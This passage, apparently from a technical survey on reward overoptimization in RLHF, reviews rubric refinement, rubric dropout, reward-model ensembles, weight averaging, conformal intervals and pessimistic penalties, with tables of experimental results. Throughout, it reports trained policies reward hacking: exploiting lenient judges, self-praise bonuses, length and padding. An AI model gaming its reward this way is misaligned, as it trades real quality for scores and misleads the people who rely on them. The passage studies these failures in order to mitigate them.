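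Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of refinement for thousands of prompts. In each round, they scored a pool of responses, took the top two, and asked GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric to distinguish between them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

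| Reward | Win rate on health questions | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Bradley–Terry, own and Gemini 2.5 Pro responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 |
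| Rubrics refined with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The initial rubrics did worse than a reward model trained on the policy's own responses, so the rubric format alone doesn't explain the improvement. Refining the rubrics raised the win rate from 21.7% to 34.4%, and pairs of strong responses helped more than pairs of weaker ones.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that a mismatch between two models' preferences would not affect the comparison. But this means the win rate measures how well the rubrics conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, which people might not share. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written criteria, are a more independent check, and they also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

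Refinement also made the rubrics more accurate on pairs of strong responses, where accuracy matters according to the theorem. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 on these pairs rose from 40.3% to 47.9%. On pairs of weaker responses, it rose less, from 66.2% to 69.8%. The figures for strong pairs are below 50% because ties count as errors. Accuracy on strong pairs can't fully explain the win rates, though. Rubrics refined with pairs from Gemini alone agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often on strong pairs (49.2%) but produced a lower win rate.

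In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. Refining the rubrics with several diverse pairs delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

### Judges that give credit too easily

A judge's errors can cause overoptimization without being large. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the total score kept rising during training while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training on health questions with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

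Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. On each of the two datasets, it began sooner for features that early in training were already more common in good responses than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with real quality, so the feature becomes more common and easier for the policy to exploit later.

Judges also make errors that nobody introduced deliberately. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it every 20 steps on 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. The training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses by the same criteria. The stronger judge's score, used as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science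 questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies using a model that judged responses against rubric criteria. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% later. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

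Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred points that the responses never stated, and gave credit for content only roughly on topic. The better judge made fewer of these mistakes, but the policy could still exploit those that remained.

### Dropping criteria at random

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. Within a step, the judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. At least three criteria always remain, and tests use the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. It is named after dropout in neural networks, which keeps a network from relying on any single unit during training.

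A policy might learn to open every answer with a tidy summary because the summary satisfies a criterion about organization. If half the criteria are missing at each step, the summary earns that reward only about half the time. The same is true of every other criterion, so on average the missing criteria change only the scale of the training signal, but they also change its noise.

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being kept, both responses have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The signal is therefore less reliable for responses that depend on one criterion, which should slow the learning of narrow tricks. Yang and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition that has not been established.

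The table shows the gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Peak, full rubric | Late score, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late score, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the late score by about 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. It raised the peak score by about 2 points on science questions but hardly changed it on medical questions. The policy still overoptimized, but less than without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better results than training to the end with dropout, especially on science questions.

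Occasional tests with the stronger judge can help identify the peak, and they are affordable even though that judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a signal that needs no judge. They show the policy a rubric, let it write responses, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric, relative to the likelihood with it. In their four main runs, this relative likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the panel of three models. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

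Dropping individual criteria works less well when several of them state the same requirement. If a rubric repeats a requirement three times, dropping each copy with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together as a group. At 8 billion parameters, this raised the late score by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science questions.

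Most settings had only one training run, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. For the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, Yang and colleagues ran ordinary dropout twice with the same setup and got late scores of 23.1% and 26.2%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than the 2-point gain for the bigger policy. The 7-point gain on science questions is harder to attribute to chance, and dropout helped there at all three model sizes.

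### Quality that the rubric leaves out

The stronger judge in the dropout experiment applied the same criteria as the training judge, so it could not detect flaws that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy trained under the stronger judge for such flaws on medical questions. Their three leading models chose the trained policy's response over the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original policy's on 78.4% without them.

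On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, and that changing the weights would be a more direct test. HealthBench's criteria have a milder imbalance, with 76% of the weight on inclusion, so some of the HealthBench gains from refined rubrics could also reflect longer and more complete answers. Random dropout would not correct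 the imbalance, because a random half of a rubric with 90% of its weight on inclusion would still have about the same proportion.

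## Penalizing disagreement among several reward models

Another remedy for overoptimization is to train several reward models on the same ratings and lower a response's score when the models disagree. In experiments since 2023, such ensembles have usually delayed or reduced overoptimization, because the policy gains less from an error that only one model makes. Ensembles do not protect against errors that all the models share.

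### Why the models disagree away from the data

Training pushes every model toward the same predictions on the rated comparisons. On other inputs, a model's scores depend on details that vary from run to run, such as its random starting weights and the order of the data. In the earlier example about detail in answers, two reward functions fit every comparison but give 3 and −3 at x = 3. Such a large gap suggests that the ratings don't determine the score there. An ensemble uses a few complete networks to detect such gaps, whereas Bayesian REX used thousands of weightings of one set of features.

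The method works only if the networks extrapolate differently. If all of them continued the trend in a straight line, they would all score x = 3 near 3, and their agreement would be misleading.

The scores also need a common zero point, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. If one model scores two responses 101 and 100 and another scores them 1 and 2, the minimum for each response comes from the second model, so the first model's ranking has no effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a small penalty to the loss to pull the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

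### Three rules for combining scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules. One takes the mean of the models' scores, and another takes the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization. The last rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The table applies the rules to three responses, with λ = 0.5.

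| Response | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.0, −0.4 | 2.20 | −0.40 | 0.43 |
| C | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B, while the other two, more cautious rules pick A. The cautious rules avoid a bad response if two of the models scored B highly because of padding. But they reject an unusually good answer if the third model scored it too low, just as ranking by the lower bound in Breakout would have rejected the best policy.

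Suppose all three models give a bad response, C, the same inflated score. C wins under every rule, and because its scores have zero variance, no value of λ would change the result.

### Five reward models against a gold model

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold model experiment with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, and they differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. In one version, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

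They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, while using either of the two cautious rules did not.

These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. In the noisy version, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single proxy's in about 58% of comparisons, whichever rule the ensemble used. With the largest proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

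In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the improvement.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the proxies disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean exploited errors that only some of the proxies made. A proxy's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict overoptimization. The policy did not overoptimize the proxy with the highest loss, but it did overoptimize others with lower losses.

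### Different pretraining, different errors

All five proxies in that experiment started from the same pretrained model. To test whether this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

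The 25 models were similarly accurate on familiar comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on human ratings of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of the same 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 26% if they did not.

The scores showed a similar pattern. A model gave its own choices an average score of 2.88, while models with the same pretraining gave those choices 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore seem to share some of their overestimates. Fine-tuning starts from the network's existing features, so two copies fine-tuned from the same network will tend to confuse the same things. A new pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the sample of text the network learns from.

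The table shows how often the response chosen by the largest reward models beat an ordinary response from the reference policy. A still larger reward model judged the comparisons.

| Reward used to choose | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
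| Minimum of five pretraining seeds | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The minimum did worse than the mean here, although cautious rules had a slight advantage on summaries with the smallest models.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and showed the limits of both kinds of ensemble. The next table shows the judge's average score for assistant replies after training against the smallest reward models.

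| KL penalty | Single model | Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | Mean of five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the weakest penalty, the pretraining ensemble did far better than the alternatives, but its policy was still worse than the one trained with a penalty of 0.05. The judge was trained on the same ratings as the ensembles, so its scores may have understated the overoptimization. Comparisons by a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more overoptimization in responses from policies trained against the largest reward models.

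### Averaging weights instead of scores

Five reward models take about five times as much memory and computation as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced both by giving a single network three output layers, and the resulting policy reached a gold score similar to that from three separate models. However, the three outputs depend on the same features, which limits how much they can differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports a comparison of ensembles designed to use fewer resources, in which adding small trainable modules inside the network worked better than adding output layers.

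Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works only if the models share their pretraining, because networks trained separately can store the same feature in different places. WARM therefore can't use the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Its models differ in the order of the data, in training settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes in the checkpoint where fine-tuning started.

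Ramé and colleagues explain the benefits of averaging reward models' weights with a simplified two-layer network. If a training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the scores from many runs multiplies the feature's effect by p, while averaging their weights multiplies it by p². For a quirk that appears in 20% of runs, these factors are 0.2 and 0.04. In a test with 25% of the labels flipped, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels. But a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full effect under either method, so a preference for length that all the models share would remain.

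A policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by the same language model that had labeled the training comparisons. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak. The ordinary ensemble in these experiments had only two members because of the computation required, though WARM also beat it when averaging only two models. Disagreement within an ensemble can serve as a warning, but WARM's averaged model produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

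### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for errors that no ensemble of their models could correct. In the human ratings of assistant replies, about 8% of replies contained lists, whether preferred or rejected. After the policy was trained against the pretraining ensemble, roughly half of its replies contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because vaguer summaries contain less that could be wrong.

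Reward models trained from different seeds still share the same ratings, network design and kind of pretraining text. If raters more often preferred slightly longer summaries, every model can learn to reward length, and none was trained on a summary so long that raters would reject it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

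Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the reward models' scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the models share. For example, three models would each give a response a score of 5 if its quality were 5 and they were right, or if its quality were 0 and they all overrated it by 5. Any calculation based only on the scores gives the same answer in both cases.

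They also derived how much an ensemble's average helps when errors are partly shared. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Without correlation, four models reduce the variance to a quarter. In tests on real reward models, four were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1.8 independent ones.

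Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its errors can't be distinguished from errors that all the models share. Two outside checks can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors.

Afrin and Shihab's comparison of rules for combining reward model scores, published in August 2026, gives little reason to prefer a complicated rule. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean score picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the best single model for 7.5%, and the other rules for 9.2% to 10.8%. Chance could explain all of the differences from the mean. The test is weak because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

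### From several scores to a distribution

Ensembles are still used. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), for instance, trains three small reward models on different random resamples of the data and uses them to estimate both the reward and its uncertainty. But researchers have usually chosen the size of the variance penalty, λ, by trial and error. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive it from a general principle. They replace a response's single score with a probability distribution over its possible rewards, then work out which single number, the effective reward, should represent that distribution in the penalized objective. The effective reward depends on whether uncertainty is treated as a reason for optimism or for caution.

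The optimistic version averages over the possible rewards. The exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so when r is uncertain, the average of this multiplier takes its place:

exp(effective reward / β) = average of exp(r/β).

If r follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average on the right is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

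effective reward = μ + σ²/(2β).

Uncertainty raises the effective reward because a one-point increase in reward raises the exponential by more than a one-point decrease lowers it.

The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who replaces the distribution with a worse one but pays a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest possible sum of the new average reward and the price. For a normal distribution, the adversary's best move is to shift the whole distribution down by some amount d, which produces a divergence of d²/(2σ²). The sum is then

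μ − d + βd²/(2σ²).

It is lowest at d = σ²/β, where it equals

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β). For any distribution, the pessimistic effective reward is −β × log(average of exp(−r/β)). It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β shrinks to zero, so the mean, worst-case and variance-penalized rules are all special cases or approximations of this formula.

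The table applies both pessimistic formulas to response B, treating its three scores as equally likely. Response A stays close to 2 throughout.

| β | General formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | −0.29 | −15.5 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation falls far below −0.4, the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate the distribution's exact shape. Even the variance is hard to estimate, and they put the typical error of an estimate from five models at 71%.

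The derivation does not fully determine λ. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary's penalty, but they note that this is only for simplicity and that the two could differ. The paper contains no experiments. For response C, the whole distribution is at 5, so both versions give an effective reward of 5.

### Intervals from a single network

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty with one network instead of several. Its method, UARM, trains the network on numerical ratings to predict quantiles, the scores that the true rating should fall below 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. For the 90% quantile, the loss is nine times as large when a rating is above the prediction as when it is equally far below. This pushes the prediction up until about 90% of ratings lie below it. UARM uses the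 predicted median as the reward.

The predicted quantiles may be too close together, so UARM corrects them with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to set the width of an interval. For each held-out rating, UARM counts how many neighboring gaps between quantiles it takes to cover that rating, always using the narrowest stretch available. It then chooses a count high enough to cover at least 90% of the held-out ratings and applies it to new responses.

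The guarantee needs few assumptions. Suppose there are 99 held-out examples and a new one from the same source. The new example's count is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. UARM uses the 90th smallest held-out count, so the interval contains the new rating with at least 90% probability. This probability is an average over all responses, and the interval may contain the rating much less often for some kinds of response. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it holds only as the amount of data grows without limit and if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones.

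UARM then uses the width of the interval to adjust training with GRPO. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. UARM converts each interval into a noise variance and computes

advantage = signal / (signal + noise) × (score − group average) / √signal.

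Here the noise is the response's own noise variance, and the signal is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. A response with a wide interval therefore has less influence.

In Pan and colleagues' example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. Among four responses, a good tip scores 8 and a long, repetitive one scores 20, and the group average is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good tip an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive response 1.66. If the noise variance is 80 for the repetitive response and 1 for each of the others, UARM lowers the repetitive response's advantage to 0.51. But it also lowers the good tip's advantage to −0.20, because the formula still uses the inflated group average. Training therefore reinforces the bad response less but still discourages the good one.

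UARM also appears to make an error when it converts the interval to noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get the standard deviation, but under a normal distribution that width is 3.29 standard deviations. The noise variance is therefore four times too large, which makes UARM more cautious than its own model implies.

To test the intervals, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses that each method was most confident about and measured how well its predicted ratings matched the actual ones. The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect match.

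| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM had the highest R² on all three datasets and a clear lead over the ensemble. Pan and colleagues state in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for predicting ratings. They leave broader tests of policy training for future work.

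### The guarantee under optimization

The conformal guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Optimization violates this assumption because, as Liu and colleagues note, it shifts the distribution of the policy's responses.

For best-of-n, the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. Suppose the held-out responses come from the reference policy, and each interval misses the true rating at most 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of n intervals misses is at most n × 10%, and this also limits how often the chosen response's interval can miss. The limit is 20% for n = 2 and reaches 100% at n = 10, where it guarantees nothing. To keep it at 10% for n = 64, each interval could miss only 0.16% of the time, which would take at least 639 held-out ratings and much wider intervals. The same kind of bound is useless for reinforcement learning, which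 can make a response thousands of times more likely.

The actual miss rate may be well below this limit, but optimization raises it. Among responses of equal quality, the one the reward model overrates most gets the highest score, and its true rating is more likely to lie below its interval. Reweighting helps only if such responses have wide intervals. An overrated response with a narrow interval keeps almost all of its advantage, so training with UARM would still favor a response like C.

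Weighted conformal prediction, one of the methods that UARM outperformed on familiar data, can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to held-out examples that the new policy is more likely to produce. But there are no held-out examples of a kind of response that appears only after optimization. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make their intervals unreliable, and they propose recalibrating the intervals during training, which would require new ratings of the policy's own responses.

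## Reward objectives that mark down unfamiliar responses

A developer can also penalize uncertainty without training several reward models or computing an interval for each response. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the developer can calculate how precisely the comparisons determine the reward along each direction in feature space, and increase the penalty where the precision is low. Researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks by penalizing distance from ordinary responses, or by training the reward model to give low scores where a policy would exploit it. These methods often reduce overoptimization, but they can also lower the scores of unfamiliar responses that really are better.

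### A lower bound that depends on direction

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fit the feature weights to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then replace the estimated reward with a lower confidence bound:

estimated reward − c × √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

Here x is the list of a response's features, measured from a reference point, and c is the weight of the penalty. The data covariance matrix Σ records how much the two responses in each compared pair differed along each feature.

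Suppose there are two features, c is 1, and Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Compared responses then typically differed by 10 units in the first feature and 1 unit in the second, which are the square roots of those entries.

| Response's features | Estimated reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | √(1/100) = 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 3) | 2.5 | √(9/1) = 3.0 | −0.5 |

A policy that maximizes the estimate picks the second response, and one that maximizes the lower bound picks the first.

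The penalty doesn't stop a policy from moving far beyond the data along a well-covered feature. A response at (30, 0) has an estimated reward of 30 and a penalty of 3, so its lower bound is 27. Allowing this would suit T-REX's running robots, but the penalty would not have stopped the feeding robot. The signed distance from spoon to mouth varied widely in the rated motions, so a penalty based on it would have been small even with the spoon behind the person's head.

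The weight c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons, n, grows, so four times as many comparisons of the same kind halve the penalty. The weight also grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible gap in reward, because when raters almost always choose the same response, it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their choices.

The penalty also depends on the reference point from which x is measured. Suppose raters compare only two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their choices give no information about the first feature, so both responses get an enormous penalty when x is measured from zero, even though the first feature is the same in both and can't affect which is better. Using one of the responses as the reference point removes the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature values in the data, much as Hadfield-Menell and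 colleagues used the average features of the training behavior.

### When the plain estimate fails

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which maximizing the estimated reward fails no matter how many comparisons there are. The example has four actions and true feature weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
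| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Raters compare B with C once and otherwise compare only A with B. B beats C 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. When B wins, the estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy picks A or B, which are at least 1 point worse than D. More comparisons between A and B don't correct the weight, because A and B differ only in the second feature. The policy's average loss therefore stays above 0.1.

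The lower confidence bound avoids this mistake. Only one of the n comparisons involves the first feature, so that feature's entry in Σ is 1/n and the square-root term for A and B grows in proportion to √n. This growth cancels the decline in c, so the penalty on A and B stays in place as n increases. The penalty on D, the best action, shrinks because the ratings cover its one nonzero feature, even though nobody compared D with anything. With high probability, the policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

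The general guarantee follows from a short argument. With high probability, the estimated reward of every policy is within that policy's penalty of the truth, so the lower bound never exceeds the true reward. For any other policy used as a standard of comparison,

true reward of the chosen policy ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of the comparison policy ≥ true reward of the comparison policy − 2 × the comparison policy's penalty.

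The factor of 2 arises because the comparison policy's estimate may already be too low by as much as its penalty, and the lower bound subtracts the penalty again.

For a policy that maximizes the plain estimate, the same reasoning gives

true reward of the chosen policy ≥ true reward of the comparison policy − the comparison policy's penalty − the chosen policy's penalty.

The last term can be very large because nothing keeps the chosen policy near the data. The plain estimate is therefore reliable only if the ratings cover every policy that optimization might choose (all-policy coverage), while the lower bound needs coverage only of the comparison policy (single-policy coverage).

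Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. These results assume that the reward is linear in fixed, known features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not be able to apply the formula directly to a neural network, and they suggest the usual KL penalty as one rough substitute.

### Distance from ordinary responses

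*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to features that a network learns. Its reward model, InfoRM, condenses each response into a short list of numbers and adds noise to them. Training penalizes the model for the amount of information these numbers contain about the response, so the network tends to keep what helps predict the ratings and drop the rest. This is called an information bottleneck.

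Miao and colleagues then measure how far a response's numbers, s, lie from those of the reference policy's responses:

distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the average and the covariance of the numbers for the reference policy's responses. This is called the Mahalanobis distance. It counts a deviation as large if the reference policy's responses rarely vary in that direction. During reinforcement learning, a multiple of the distance is subtracted from the reward. The formula looks like the penalty in the lower confidence bound, but its Σ describes what the reference policy writes and contains no information about which differences people have rated.

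The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The table shows how often the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty beat or lost to each of four alternatives. Each range covers results across the four language models, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
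|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 65–76% | 7–11% | 34–45% | 16–27% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 38–51% | 14–21% | 50–57% | 9–19% |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 51–62% | 13–17% | 30–33% | 24–28% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 26–32% | 19–28% | 35–44% | 16–20% |

On helpfulness prompts, the distance penalty did only slightly better than no penalty, while the KL penalty did much worse than both. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM still overoptimized without a penalty, the distance penalty helped more clearly.

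Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a warning. If the reference policy's numbers follow a normal distribution, only 1% of its responses should lie beyond a certain distance, and a sharp rise in that share during training suggests overoptimization. They had no gold score to confirm this, so they asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were excessively cautious, off target, wordy or repetitive. The flagged responses had much larger distances than the others. The trained policies' other responses mostly stayed close to the reference policy's, so in these tests ordinary improvement did not make responses unfamiliar.

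The outliers appeared in InfoRM's compressed features but not in those of a standard reward model, so the warning depends on the bottleneck. But a response that is unusual only in a feature the network has dropped will look ordinary, a weakness that compression shares with the embedding in Bayesian REX.

### A novelty detector for best-of-n

A detector can also learn what typical responses look like without a formula for distance. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turn an exploration bonus from reinforcement learning into a penalty. The original bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts poorly. For the penalty, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract its squared error on a new response from that response's score.

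The detector was trained on responses that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and it needed no ratings or correct answers. The tests used best-of-n with up to 512 draws, about 5.2 nats by the usual formula, on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and non-mathematical reasoning problems from BigBench-Hard. Each cell shows the accuracy at 512 draws, then the highest accuracy at any number of draws.

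| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5%, peak 79.3% | 81.1%, peak 82.6% | 80.3%, peak 81.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5%, peak 11.5% | 10.1%, peak 12.3% | 11.9%, peak 13.6% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7%, peak 17.3% | 11.0%, peak 18.5% | 22.1%, peak 22.9% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model and picking the response the detector rated most typical. This did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on both other tests. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model halved the accuracy. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that typical responses are a safe choice when a reward model is poor, but weaker evidence on whether a penalty can help a good reward model find unusually good responses.

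The detector learned, in part, to recognize the expected format. The reward model ranked one long, wrong solution first of 1,000, although it lacked the requested line with the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct solution to another problem included that line and rose from 976th to first. The penalty could also lower the rank of a correct solution in an unfamiliar format.

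Yu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty with a mixing weight from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. A detector trained to reproduce the features of a random network reached at most 74.9%, so the penalty depends on features that the reward model has learned.

Larger detector networks reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error of the small ones but led to slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network this capable also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, so those responses no longer stand out.

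They also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the penalty's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows in proportion to √(log n), under assumptions they call somewhat strong.

### Pessimism without knowing where the data came from

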